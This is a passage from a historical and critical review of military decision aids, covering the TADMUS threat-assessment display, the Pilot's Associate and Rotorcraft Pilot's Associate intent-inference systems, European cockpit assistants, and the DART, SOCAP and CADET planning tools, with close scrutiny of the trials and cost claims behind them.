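Only eight teams were tested, and the statistics may make the results look firmer than they are. The published statistical tests appear to treat the runs as 16 separate pairs, but each team contributed two pairs, and a good team is likely to do well in both. The researchers also lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so most of the benefit might have come from just one of them, such as the altitude graph or the priority list.

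The researchers dropped the comparison to normal values module from the second version because officers neither liked it nor used it as intended. The module was the most literal attempt to support feature matching, the officers' usual method, but the track history served the same purpose and was popular. Perhaps officers recognise a movement more readily than a row of separate squares, though opinions from eight teams are weak evidence for that.

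Naval experts with long command experience had also shaped the aid's design, and naval experts defined good performance in the trial. The five who chose the critical contacts were independent of the teams, but they probably shared the designers' ideas about which aircraft deserve attention, so the aid would have scored well even if those ideas were mistaken.

### An aid that gave no wrong advice

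No published trial report describes a run in which the aid labelled an airliner a threat or an attacker harmless. The scenarios were ambiguous, but the aid received its track data directly from the simulator. It was therefore never tested with duplicate tracks or with a signal attached to the wrong aircraft, errors that data fusion can produce at sea.

Officers often asked for a way to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments, which suggests that some disagreed with it. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often these disagreements arose or who was right. The trial therefore measured how much the aid helps officers when it works, but not how much it harms their decisions when it misleads them. It could mislead them often at sea, where attackers are so rare that even a fairly accurate system will raise many false alarms.

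The researchers could easily have added a harder test by giving one aircraft in each scenario the wrong label and counting how many officers rejected that label. This would have shown whether the list of counter-evidence worked under time pressure. The list was the only module designed specifically to stop officers from accepting a plausible but mistaken story, and the trial's only evidence that it would do so is the officers' opinion.

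### The second version

The second version used two touch screens and added a map linked to the other modules. A row of buttons along the bottom replaced the priority list and showed 18 contacts instead of ten. The buttons changed places as priorities changed, and the designers hoped the movement would catch the eye of an officer fixated on one aircraft. Alerts showed their age in minutes, so officers no longer had to work it out from a clock time. An officer could also switch the whole display to another friendly ship's point of view to check whether that ship was the real target.

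Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested whether people could operate the aid. It missed two targets, which were that users should complete 90 per cent of a set of tasks and find the system at least "somewhat easy" to use. It met the third, that they should be at least "somewhat satisfied" with it. All the participants said they enjoyed working with it and thought it would be a significant step forward. People can evidently like a system they can't yet use properly, which is a reason not to make too much of the high ratings in the earlier trial.

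### Combining the aid with training

The programme's final experiment tested the aid together with training. In *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002) compared eight teams that had both with eight that had neither. Each team had six members, all from a Navy officers' course. In the teams with the aid, only the captain and the tactical action officer used it, but all six members learned to question their assessments and to review their teamwork after each scenario. These teams shared information, communicated and led significantly better than the others.

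The researchers then calculated an "efficiency" score for each person, to see whether better performance came at the price of more effort:

efficiency = (team performance − personal workload) ÷ √2

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average. If a team performs half a standard deviation above average and a member reports a workload half a standard deviation below average, that member scores (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 1.41, or about 0.7.

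| Average efficiency | Aid and training | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and tactical action officer | 0.199 | −0.315 |
| The other four members | −0.049 | 0.081 |

Johnston, Fiore and colleagues concluded that the aid had helped the two people who used it. The figures support this more for workload than for performance. All six members of a team share one performance score, so any gap between the rows within a column must come from reported workload. The two leaders reported a workload about 0.56 standard deviations higher than their colleagues' in teams with neither the aid nor the training, and about 0.35 lower in teams with both. An aid that takes over some of the remembering could well have that effect, but training that taught people to support their leaders might too.

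The teams with the aid outscored the others most in planning and carrying out actions that were correct but late. For actions taken on time, the groups' efficiency scores were almost the same. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues suggest that the teams with the aid did better because they worked more deliberately. Against an aircraft like 7022, though, a correct warning given after its time window may be worth very little.

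The experiment cannot separate the effect of the aid from that of the training. The researchers could not assign teams at random, and the trained teams took part for two days while the others took part for one. Five other teams had used the aid without the training in 1998, but Johnston and colleagues ran those sessions mainly to refine the procedure, and the published analysis leaves them out. During the training, instructors also replayed a scenario on the aid, pausing at the difficult moments. Some of the benefit may have come from these replays, where time pressure did not matter.

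### A closer look at the threat label

Researchers had studied the threat label and the ranking the least. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher judged the aid a success overall, but reported that experienced Navy personnel thought its method of ranking threats "overly simplistic". They described a series of studies of how officers judge a threat, and a new model based on those studies.

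The studies identified 18 cues, and an officer typically used between six and 13 of them. The six most important were where the aircraft came from, its transponder reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a civil air lane, and its radar signals. In the model, an officer first decides what type of aircraft it probably is, which sets a starting threat level and a set of expectations. The officer then checks the six main cues against those expectations, and goes on to others only if one does not fit. Each reading also raises or lowers the threat level. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 points and 500 knots adds 1.8.

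If an officer took 7022 for an airliner and expected it to be above 20,000 feet, an altitude of 10,000 feet would not fit, and the officer would look at more cues. But the studies found no sign that officers then changed their minds about the type of aircraft. Instead they adjusted the threat rating, and in about 36 per cent of cases with unexpected data they added an explanation, such as another cause for the odd reading. Something similar seems to have happened aboard the Vincennes.

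A program based on the model gave ratings that correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, and it differed from them no more than they differed from one another. The program therefore imitated officers well, but the comparison did not test whether it or the officers judged the aircraft correctly. If the program also sticks with its first assessment of an aircraft, it will agree with the officer because both have the same bias. Liebhaber and Feher included protection against such biases among their requirements for a display. They also recommended showing the threat level as high, medium or low, because officers felt that a number implied more precision than anyone had.

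### What reached the fleet

The Navy planned to test the second version aboard a ship in 1999. By then, Johnston and colleagues had reported that parts of the display were going into the Multi-Modal Watchstation, an experimental console meant to let a smaller team run a combat information center. This transfer between research programmes does not show that the complete aid entered service. The developers had written in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that much work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them.

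In 2002 Liebhaber and Feher described a typical combat information center as having more than 20 consoles with up to eight different screen formats. Crews still wrote critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad.

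## Working out what the crew is trying to do: the Pilot's Associate programmes

The TADMUS aid gave details of whichever aircraft an officer selected. A fighter pilot with a missile approaching has both hands on the controls and may not have time to select anything. From the mid-1980s the US Air Force and DARPA tried to build a cockpit aid, called the Pilot's Associate, that would monitor the pilot's actions, infer the pilot's goal and help achieve it. Engineers came to use the term "associate system" for any set of cooperating programs meant to behave like a capable junior crew member, one who follows the human's lead but sometimes takes the initiative.

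Human crews already work this way. John Zenyuh and colleagues at Search Technology, a company that worked on the programme, wrote in Taylor and Reising that experienced crews in two-seat combat aircraft might speak only once every 10 to 15 seconds. They concluded that each person must understand the other's aims well enough to act without much discussion.

The Mission Management Aid, a British prototype, offered attack pilots new routes and other changes to accept or reject. Nine aircrew assessed it during a simulated mission. J. M. Davies of British Aerospace reported in the same volume that the prototype showed how easily such a system could overload a pilot with interruptions, and that pilots would need protection from it at crucial moments.

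An aid that guesses the pilot's intent can hide information the pilot needs if it guesses wrong. For example, if it infers that the pilot wants to attack when the pilot is trying to escape, it may show the weapons display instead of the threat display.

### Five expert systems in one cockpit

Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, described the system from the inside, since Sheila Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the programme and Carl Lizza its manager. It had five parts:

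- situation assessment, which worked out what was happening outside the aircraft;
- system status, which monitored the aircraft's own equipment;
- a tactics planner, which responded to immediate threats;
- a mission planner, which adjusted the plan that the pilot had received before take-off;
- a pilot interface, which connected the other four to the pilot.

Suppose a fuel valve sticks. System status detects the fault, and the mission planner works out whether the aircraft can still reach its target and return. If the tactics planner is dealing with a missile, the interface should delay the fuel message for a few seconds. It can time the message this way only if it has some estimate of what the pilot is doing.

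DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million to build a version for air combat and McDonnell $8.8 million for one to help attack ground targets. According to the Good Science Project, both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter. The designers wanted the system to recognise about 50 spoken commands, which would free the pilot's hands. But a command such as "fire" gives a computer very little information about the pilot's wider aim.

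When Lockheed's engineers combined the expert systems, they found that each pursued its own objective and that the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. For example, a tactics planner might recommend a hard turn away from a threat while a mission planner recommended holding course to save fuel. To address this, the engineers used a plan-goal graph, which gave all the systems the same account of what the pilot wanted.

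### From actions to goals

A plan-goal graph is a stored diagram in which goals and plans alternate. Each goal sits above the plans that could achieve it, and each plan sits above the smaller goals it requires. The lowest level contains actions that the computer can detect, such as moving the throttle. One plan is enough to achieve a goal, but a plan normally needs all of its smaller goals. Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990), in *Computer-aided fighter pilots*, called the graph the key to the system's design and wrote that the system could make recommendations "without stopping to quiz pilots".

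To infer an intention, the program works up from the bottom of the graph:

1. It detects an action.
2. It finds every plan that includes this action.
3. It finds the goals that those plans serve, and rejects any that do not fit the situation or the pilot's earlier actions.
4. If one explanation remains, it updates the pilot's current goal. If several remain, it waits for another action.

Here is a small example, with invented details. A pilot is on patrol when an enemy fighter appears to the left, in roughly the same direction as the pilot's base. The graph contains three plans that might apply:

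| Pilot's action | Attack, to destroy the fighter | Evade a missile, to survive | Return to base, to save fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns hard left | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Reduces engine power | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Releases flares | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

The turn alone does not show what the pilot intends. Reducing power rules out the attack, because in this graph an attacker needs speed, but the pilot could still be saving fuel or cooling the engine to evade a heat-seeking missile. Releasing flares shows that the pilot is evading a missile. The interface can then show the missile's direction and remove the fuel figures, and the mission planner can delay suggesting a new route.

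By then, the pilot has already carried out much of the evasion without help. If the program had inferred evasion after the second action, it could have helped sooner, but it would have been wrong whenever a pilot was going home. Other evidence can resolve the ambiguity earlier. If situation assessment has detected a missile launch, for instance, that is probably enough to explain the hard turn.

An action that fits none of the plans is harder to deal with, because it may be a mistake or a sensible tactic that nobody has put into the graph. Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell, also writing in Taylor and Reising, thought that collecting such knowledge was perhaps the largest problem in building an associate. Engineers had to store the same tactic in one form for the planner and another for the interface, and revise both when equipment or tactics changed.

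Honeywell built a learning program to reduce this work. It analysed simulator flights in which a pilot achieved a known goal by a method the Pilot's Associate lacked. The program worked out why the method succeeded, then wrote a general version for the tactics planner and a list of the information a pilot would need while using it. Miller and Riley reported that the program cut the time needed to add a plan from about a week to about an hour. Human judges found its lists as accurate as engineers' lists, and more complete. The tests mainly covered ways of defeating surface-to-air missile sites, so they are weaker evidence for air combat, where an opponent can react in many more ways.

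### Thirty minutes of flight in three hours

In 1988 two teams demonstrated early versions of the Pilot's Associate. Boeing's engineers connected prototypes of four expert systems to a flight simulator (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988, *Pilots's Associate Demonstration One*). Lockheed's demonstration in March was more ambitious. Its system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, recommended evasive action and released flares.

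Lockheed's system took 180 minutes to do the computing for 30 minutes of flight. At that rate, it would have needed a minute to work through the last ten seconds before a missile arrived. The managers did not regard this as a setback, because much of the software ran on slower machines than they could have used, and they expected better ones by about 1990.

Faster computers could give only limited help. *Reasoning in realtime for the pilot associate*, a master's thesis, pointed out that most of the methods a Pilot's Associate would use were searches whose running time grew exponentially. If a pilot has five options at each step, a program that looks six steps ahead must consider 5⁶, or 15,625, sequences, and one that looks seven steps ahead must consider 78,125. A computer six times faster would have brought Lockheed's demonstration up to real time, but extending such a search by one step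 would have used up nearly all of that gain. The thesis explored dividing the work among many processors, which shortens the running time but does not stop its exponential growth.

A second Lockheed demonstration, in November 1989, used faster machines and programming languages and coped with less perfect sensor data. The Air Force wanted a version that could help fly missions within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. One reason, according to the Good Science Project, was that the system could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the resulting positions.

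This is a serious weakness for intent inference. The worked example began with "turns hard left" as a given, but a real system has to identify the turn from a stream of headings, speeds and bank angles. If it misidentifies the manoeuvre, it will start from the wrong place in the graph.

Banks and Lizza concluded that the programme had often needed technology that did not exist, including methods for reasoning under uncertainty, techniques for modelling the pilot, and software tools. They also thought engineers lacked good ways to check a knowledge-based system of this size. The programme does not seem to have neglected testing, since *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) described a sequence of tests that ran from simulated combat to real-time trials and an evaluation with pilots.

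Some of the people involved lost confidence in modelling the pilot. Hammer, who had helped write the 1990 article on the plan-goal graph, reported with colleagues from Search Technology in Taylor and Reising that psychological models of a pilot's intentions, workload and attention had not been effective. The models required information about the pilot's mental state that a computer could not obtain. The group preferred rules about situations that a computer could observe. On final approach, for instance, the landing gear should be down, and if it isn't, the system can warn the pilot whatever the reason.

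An aid that ignores the pilot's intentions suits routine flying, where the right action is often the same whatever the pilot has in mind. Combat is harder, because a pilot who meets an enemy may reasonably attack, hide or leave, and needs different information for each. The aid would have to show all of it or make the pilot choose what to see.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army continued the work with a five-year, $80 million programme for a future attack and scout helicopter. Boeing led the companies that built the associate. The pilot and copilot could exchange tasks during a flight, so the associate had to infer who was doing each task as well as what the task was.

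A helicopter crew's next action is also harder to predict than a fighter pilot's. A fighter has to keep moving, but a helicopter can slow down, stop or hover behind a hill, and its crew can often do things in a different order. Miller and Riley wrote that the designers therefore emphasised goals more than scripts of tasks. If the associate can infer that the crew wants to avoid detection, it can give some useful help before it has inferred how they plan to do it.

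*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) explained how the parts fitted together. Data fusion combined the sensor reports, and two assessment functions examined the battlefield and the helicopter's own condition. Six planners then proposed plans for the route, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. The Cockpit Information Manager selected which of the resulting information to show.

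The manager relied on a network of all the tasks the crew might perform, which the mission's planners adapted before take-off. Each task had conditions that started and ended it. Some conditions came from the sensors, but sensors can be wrong, and they could not detect small-arms fire. The intent estimator therefore also compared the crew's actions with stored patterns. If the pilot began to weave while the crew swung the weapons round and used the radio, the associate could infer that they were under fire.

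The crew could see what the associate had inferred. Four small lit buttons in front of each crew member showed the current phase of the mission and the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. If one was wrong, the crew member could press the button and correct it. This was a sensible compromise because the crew could find a wrong guess before it caused much trouble, without the associate interrupting them with questions.

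Whenever the tasks changed, the manager looked for a new arrangement of the displays. Each task came with a ranked list of the information it required. The manager put together one arrangement and scored it, with penalties for leaving out something important, surprising the pilots, changing the displays unnecessarily and demanding too much work. It used any remaining time to look for arrangements with better scores, then chose the best one it had found. This dealt with part of the speed problem seen in the Pilot's Associate, because a slow search would produce a less suitable display rather than a late one.

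### Two minutes in the cockpit

Miller and Hannen illustrated the process with a reconnaissance flight on which the crew meets an unexpected enemy. The whole sequence takes about two minutes.

| Stage | What the crew does | What the displays show |
|---|---|---|
| Flying in | Follows the planned route | A map of a wide area, with routes and navigation marks |
| Unexpected threat | Manoeuvres to avoid detection, scans with the sensors and sends a report | A sensor page, a flight page and a closer map, with enemy positions and weapon ranges in place of navigation marks |
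| Attack | Chooses a firing position and a weapon, fires and checks the damage | A weapons page in place of the copilot's flight page, and a recommended firing position |
| Flying out | Leaves the area | The wide map and navigation marks again |

The sensors can trigger the first change by themselves. The second depends on inference, because a crew that has found an enemy may decide not to attack. When the associate infers that the crew will attack, it shows the recommended firing position in a window, with nine scores explaining the choice. The window is large enough to hide an enemy symbol, so the manager tries to place it as close as possible to where the pilots expect it without covering anything important.

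The manager chose only from pages and symbols the pilots had already learned, because the designers thought crews would not accept a display the computer had generated for the occasion. That limited how closely a display could fit a situation, but a pilot who has only seconds to find a number is probably better off with a familiar page.

The associate could also divide tasks between the crew and the computer, within limits that the pilots had approved in advance.

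### What eight pilots thought of it

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tried the associate in Boeing's helicopter simulator at Mesa, Arizona. Each pilot had about 14 hours of classes and 11 hours of practice. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half with the associate and half without. People played the wingmen, the artillery and the headquarters, which could change the crew's orders during a mission.

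Both conditions used the same advanced cockpit, with its new sensors, radios and targeting equipment. This was a good choice, because the equipment was helpful by itself. In another simulation for the same programme, described in Heers and Casper's *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (1998), pilots reported less workload and better situation awareness with the advanced equipment than with older equipment. If Miller and Hannen had used the older cockpit as their baseline, they could not have said how much of any improvement came from the associate.

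| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | 57 without the associate, 46 with it |
| How often it recognised that the crew was responding to a threat | 4.15 out of 5, or about "frequently" |
| How often it inferred such a response by mistake | 2.40 out of 5, between "seldom" and "now and then" |
| Usefulness of the four buttons | 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 |
| Pilots who left all the display functions on | 8 out of 8 |

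The fall in workload was statistically significant. Ratings of time pressure, one component of workload, fell from 62 to 46. Pilots also said the manager was almost always predictable, which may explain why they tolerated its mistakes. Three of the four display functions met the study's preset standard, an average of 3.5 out of 5. The developers still wanted to improve where the windows appeared and how the map moved and zoomed.

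The false triggers were a particular problem during deliberate attacks. A crew carrying out a planned attack may manoeuvre and aim its weapons much like a crew reacting to a surprise, so the associate may not be able to distinguish the two from their actions alone. If it mistook a planned attack for a reaction, it would rearrange the displays even though the crew was following its plan.

All of these figures are opinions. The rating of 4.15 is the pilots' impression of how often the associate recognised their intention, and it cannot be converted into a percentage of correct inferences. Pilots rated their effectiveness more than half a point out of five higher with the associate, but reported no significant difference on the performance part of the workload questionnaire. Miller and Hannen suggested that the pilots had judged their performance against what they ought to manage with the equipment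 they had. The associate may instead have made the missions easier without making the crews more successful. Records of targets found and helicopters lost could have settled this, but the team was still analysing the performance data.

The pilots' decision to leave the functions on is better evidence than a rating, because they could have switched any of them off before or during a mission. But they had just spent two weeks with the people building the associate, learning to use it. The sample was also small, and the workload analysis appears to treat the eight pilots as independent, although each pair flew its missions together.

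The study left out much of what made the system an associate. The developers lacked the time or money to include task allocation in the simulation, and the intent estimator covered only one task, responding to an unexpected threat. The associate therefore only had to answer a yes-or-no question. In a full network it would have to distinguish dozens of tasks, some very similar, and two crew members might be working on different ones. The 1998 results are encouraging for automatic display management, but they provide little evidence of whether a computer could follow a crew's intentions through an entire mission.

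### In the air

Boeing (1998) announced the start of flight tests in a modified Apache Longbow helicopter in October 1998. Boeing (1999) reported that the aircraft had flown more than 90 hours by the following July, but that the technology needed further tests before the Army could field it. In October 1999, Boeing announced that the total had reached more than 91 successful sorties after two months of flying at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It also reported more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August.

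The flights showed that an associate could run aboard a real helicopter, a considerable advance on Lockheed's 1988 demonstration. But in its announcements Boeing gave the number of sorties and hours flown, and did not compare crews that had the associate with crews that did not, so they don't show whether it helped anyone find more targets, survive more often or make fewer mistakes.

### European cockpit assistants

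France's Copilote Electronique and Germany's CASSY both tried to infer a pilot's intentions, but they began with very different kinds of flying. The French defence procurement agency launched its project in 1986 for combat aircraft. By 1994 five companies and an aerospace medicine institute were beginning a three-year phase that would simulate strike and escort missions in the Rafale fighter, without requiring the software to run in real time. Thierry Joubert and colleagues wrote in Taylor and Reising that recognising intentions was promising but difficult, and hoped that detailed plans made before each flight would make it easier. The institute, which had also studied reconnaissance pilots, advised the designers that an ideal solution is useless to a pilot who has no time to understand it.

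CASSY, from the German armed forces' university in Munich, assisted pilots on civil instrument flights, where published procedures and air traffic controllers determine most of what a pilot should do next. The system compared the pilot's actions with the expected ones and checked whether any difference matched a known intention, such as going around a thunderstorm. If it did, CASSY revised the flight plan. If not, it warned the pilot of a possible mistake. In June 1994 it flew for 11 hours between busy German airports. Its developers reported in Taylor and Reising that it detected pilots' errors, some of them deliberate, and that false warnings were infrequent and never critical, but they did not publish counts. CAMA was a related German project for military crews.

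CASSY flew four years before the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, probably partly because its problem was narrower. A short list of intentions covers most cases for an airline pilot, who has few good reasons to leave the planned route, whereas a fighter pilot may leave it at any moment and may be trying to make the move hard to interpret.

### What became of associate systems

By the mid-2000s engineers in at least five countries had run more than 15 major associate programmes, costing at least $240 million in total. Some of the work moved outside the armed forces. Honeywell joined the seven largest American petrochemical companies and two software firms in a $16.6 million project to help plant operators handle emergencies, which the company described in *Abnormal Situation Management*. A large plant might have 30 or more operators spread over a few square miles. Miller and Riley thought that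 an associate serving all of them would sometimes have to pass on a supervisor's orders, so it could not simply defer to whoever was using it.

Boeing hoped to transfer the helicopter technology to the Army's planned Comanche helicopter, the Joint Strike Fighter and unmanned aircraft. Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power* reported that the Army and Boeing believed the system was ready for operational aircraft. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004. That November, StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2004) reported that the Army was ready to install the associate in its Apaches. This is weak evidence that the Army installed it, and it doesn't show how crews used it.

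## Making and checking plans: from moving an army to planning a battle

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had about two minutes to follow its crew from one situation to the next. Officers who plan an army's movement or a battle usually have hours or days, and they know a lot about their own forces. Their problem is detail, because a plan can contain hundreds of movements and changing one can disrupt many others.

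### Moving an army to Saudi Arabia

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent forces to Saudi Arabia in an operation called Desert Shield. For every unit, transport planners had to decide what would travel, from which port or airfield, by ship or aircraft, and in what order. They kept these decisions in a large database, the time-phased force deployment data, which headquarters around the world had to share.

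Their computers made this work slow. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack wrote in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992) that creating or changing the database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. Planners could simulate a deployment to see whether they had enough ships and aircraft, but days often passed between running the simulation and changing the plan.

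DART put the database, an editor and two simulation models on one workstation. A planner would use it roughly like this:

1. Load the plan and correct any errors in it.
2. Enter the aircraft, ships and ports that are available.
3. Simulate the movement.
4. Look at maps and graphs of what arrives when, and where capacity runs out.
5. Change the plan and run the simulation again.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three units have to fly to a port and the aircraft can deliver 400 tons a day between them:

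| Unit | Cargo (tons) | Needed by | Total cargo due by then | Total airlift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery | 1,200 | Day 5 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Infantry battalion | 2,400 | Day 10 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Engineer battalion | 6,000 | Day 22 | 9,600 | 8,800 |

The first two units arrive on time, but on day 22 the aircraft still have 800 tons to deliver, and they do not finish until day 24. A planner who looked at the units one at a time could miss this, because 22 days of flights would easily carry the engineers if nobody else needed the aircraft. DART could plot the cargo due against the transport available, which made the shortfall obvious.

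One way to fix the plan is to send 2,000 tons of the engineers' heavy equipment on a ship that takes 20 days. The aircraft then finish on day 19. But if the port can unload only 1,000 tons a day, the ship is not empty until the end of day 22, and any delay at sea will make the engineers late. Sending 1,000 tons by sea is a little safer, because the ship is empty on day 21 and the aircraft finish halfway through day 22.

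Here the software finds the shortage and the planner thinks of the repair, and DART seems to have worked mostly this way. Berliner and colleagues list its main benefits as faster workstations, a design that could connect to other systems, a graphical interface, a set of planning functions that worked together, and a modern database, none of which needs AI. But they do credit "intelligent systems technologies" with letting planners explore the data, ask what-if questions and find errors. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, go further, saying that AI research made "major contributions" to DART. AI researchers certainly supplied much of the funding, the people and the habit of building prototypes quickly, but it is harder to identify a decision in the Gulf deployment that depended on a program's reasoning.

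DART's developers worked very fast. Major Steve Cross had proposed a crisis-planning initiative in May 1990, and DARPA originally wanted DART as a testbed for research. Then US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, asked for help with Desert Shield. The concept of operations is dated 30 October and the functional specification 10 November. The users' manual, test plan and test report are all dated 16 November. Transportation Command and European Command used DART that winter, and the developers held 12 progress reviews over the following year while users reported faults and asked for changes.

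According to Berliner and colleagues, by 1992 planners could simulate a plan, change it and try again in minutes, a process that had often taken days. They describe this in general terms and give no timed trials. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* reports that the time needed to produce a deployment plan fell from four days to hours. Both figures can be right, because a complete plan takes many rounds of simulation and correction. Neither figure is evidence that the plans were better or that troops arrived sooner.

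Even with DART, planners struggled to keep up with a crisis. Retired General Paul Selva, a former head of Transportation Command, told Breaking Defense (2024) that proper airlift calculations still took days, or perhaps hours if planners were really fast. The crisis was usually under way before they finished, so they relied heavily on estimates.

### The claim that DART repaid 30 years of research

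Many accounts of DART say that it saved enough money to pay for decades of government research on AI. The earliest dated version of this claim seems to be in the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which Charles (1995), in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*, dates to August 1994. The assessment states that DART "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous 30 years. The word "reportedly" suggests that the department got the claim from another source.

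The claim changed as people repeated it. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites the Commerce report, but says DART repaid all of the US government's investment in AI, not only DARPA's. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, names DARPA as the source. Hedberg (2002) attributes the claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, and adds that DART repaid the money within a few months. In another version, DART had repaid it by 1995. The version Roland and Shiman repeat covers only Strategic Computing's spending on AI, a much smaller sum.

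Reis may well have started it. He left DARPA in November 1991, so if he said it as director, his statement came almost three years before the Commerce report. But when DARPA (2007) interviewed him about those years, his examples of the agency's work in the Gulf War were infrared beacons for vehicles and a computer reconstruction of a tank battle. Asked what he was most proud of, he named the agency's response to the war and mentioned radar aircraft and stealth, but not DART.

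None of these accounts states how much DART saved or how the saving was calculated, and there seems to be no published calculation. It would require an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost without DART, in extra flights, chartered ships and idle troops. The research spending to be recovered was large. The Commerce Department put defence spending on AI research at about $125 million a year around 1990, which at that rate comes to $1 billion over eight years. Moving an army across the world is expensive enough that a saving on this scale is possible. However, Desert Shield had been going for over three months when DART's first manual appeared, so DART could have affected only the later part of the movement. Without a calculation, the claim is best treated as an enthusiastic remark by people who had a research budget to defend.

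### Breaking a goal into tasks

DART became the first demonstration of a larger programme, the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative. (ARPA was DARPA's name from 1993 to 1996, and Rome Laboratory belonged to the Air Force.) *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative* (Cross and Owens, 1995) dates the programme to 1990 and describes its aim as a network of planning staffs who share software and revise their plans continuously. Tate puts its total funding up to 1998 at $66 million.

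BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) explains how the initiative was supposed to move ideas out of universities. Academic groups worked on planning methods, industrial laboratories combined them in experiments, and the most promising combinations went into demonstrations for military users. The second demonstration was SOCAP, a program from the research institute SRI International that generated plans for large operations. SRI passed SOCAP's output to DART, which estimated whether the forces could be transported in time.

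SOCAP relied on a planner called SIPE-2, which breaks a goal into smaller and smaller tasks. Researchers call the resulting structure a hierarchical task network. Take the port in the earlier example, and suppose that the goal is to have it secure and working soon after day 22. The planner would proceed like this:

1. It looks in its knowledge base for a method of securing a port whose conditions hold. One method might be to protect the port from air attack, guard the land around it and repair the docks.
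2. It replaces the goal with those three tasks.
3. It assigns a unit to each: the air-defence battery, the infantry and the engineers.
4. It breaks each task down again. "Repair the docks" becomes loading the engineers' equipment, moving it, unloading it and starting work.
5. It stops when every task is something a unit can simply be ordered to do.

At each step the planner also checks constraints. The engineers cannot start before their equipment arrives, the infantry cannot guard two ports at once, and the flights together cannot carry more than 400 tons a day. If a choice breaks a constraint, a planner of this kind can go back and try another unit or method.

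This approach makes an enormous search manageable, because the program considers only methods that specialists have already described. But like other expert systems, the program will miss any method that nobody has stored, such as unloading over a beach when the docks are unusable.

Events also upset good plans. Wilkins and Myers (1996) argued in *Asynchronous Dynamic Replanning in a Multiagent Planning Architecture* that planning software in a changing environment must keep responding to events while it makes and carries out plans. SRI developed this idea further in a later DARPA programme for the commanders of air campaigns. The software described in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 2000) scans a finished plan and sets up monitors for things that could make it fail. When a monitor detects one, the software finds and repairs the affected parts of the plan.

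In the port example, a monitor might watch for the ship's departure. If the ship breaks down before loading, the software traces the consequences to the engineers' heavy equipment and the dock repairs. The air-defence battery's flights can stay as they are. Flying all the equipment would bring back the two-day delay, so the plan needs another ship, a later deadline or more aircraft. Raising the airlift from 400 to 440 tons a day would be just enough. Changing only the affected tasks saves computing, but it probably helps the staff more, since they have already sent out orders and would not want the whole plan rearranged because of one ship.

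Myers tested the software against a simulator and described an early version as "somewhat shallow and brittle". DARPA ended the programme in December 1998, before the team had finished its work on plans that could still succeed when knowledge was incomplete. The developers had shown that software could repair plans automatically, but they did not know how often it would produce a repair that a commander would accept.

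### From a commander's sketch to a battle plan

Staff officers planning a battle have to consider what the enemy will do, which transport planners can mostly leave to others. In the US Army, a commander gives the staff a sketch and a short written statement for each possible course of action. A typical line might order one task force to attack along a certain route and finish destroying an enemy battalion. The staff must turn the sketch and statement into hundreds of timed tasks for tanks, artillery, scouts, engineers and supply units, and test the result against what the enemy might do.

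Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which the Army began to fund in 1996. For a division of 12,000 soldiers, they write, three or four officers would typically spend two to eight hours on one course of action. CADET took an electronic sketch of a course of action with two to 20 high-level tasks and expanded it into as many as 500 detailed tasks in about 20 seconds on a laptop. DARPA also used CADET in Command Post of the Future.

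Its designers could not handle tasks, timing, routes and losses one after another, because each affects the others. If a battalion takes a longer road to stay hidden, it may reach a bridge after the enemy does. It then has to fight for the bridge, so it loses vehicles, uses more ammunition and needs a resupply that was not in the plan. CADET therefore built the plan in small portions and updated everything after each one:

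1. It picks the most important and most tightly constrained tasks that still lack detail, and uses rules to expand them into 10 to 20 smaller activities.
2. It adds likely enemy reactions and suitable countermeasures.
3. It works out when each new activity can happen and assigns a unit.
4. It finds a route across a network of passable terrain, choosing for speed or for concealment.
5. It estimates losses and the use of fuel and ammunition.
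6. It returns to the first step until nothing is left to expand.

Each portion was about five per cent of the finished plan, and much larger or much smaller portions led to worse plans. The loss estimates came from a published formula for battle casualties that the developers had adjusted to match officers' judgement. In one sample plan, a unit starts a period with 92 per cent of its weapons and ends it with 78 per cent.

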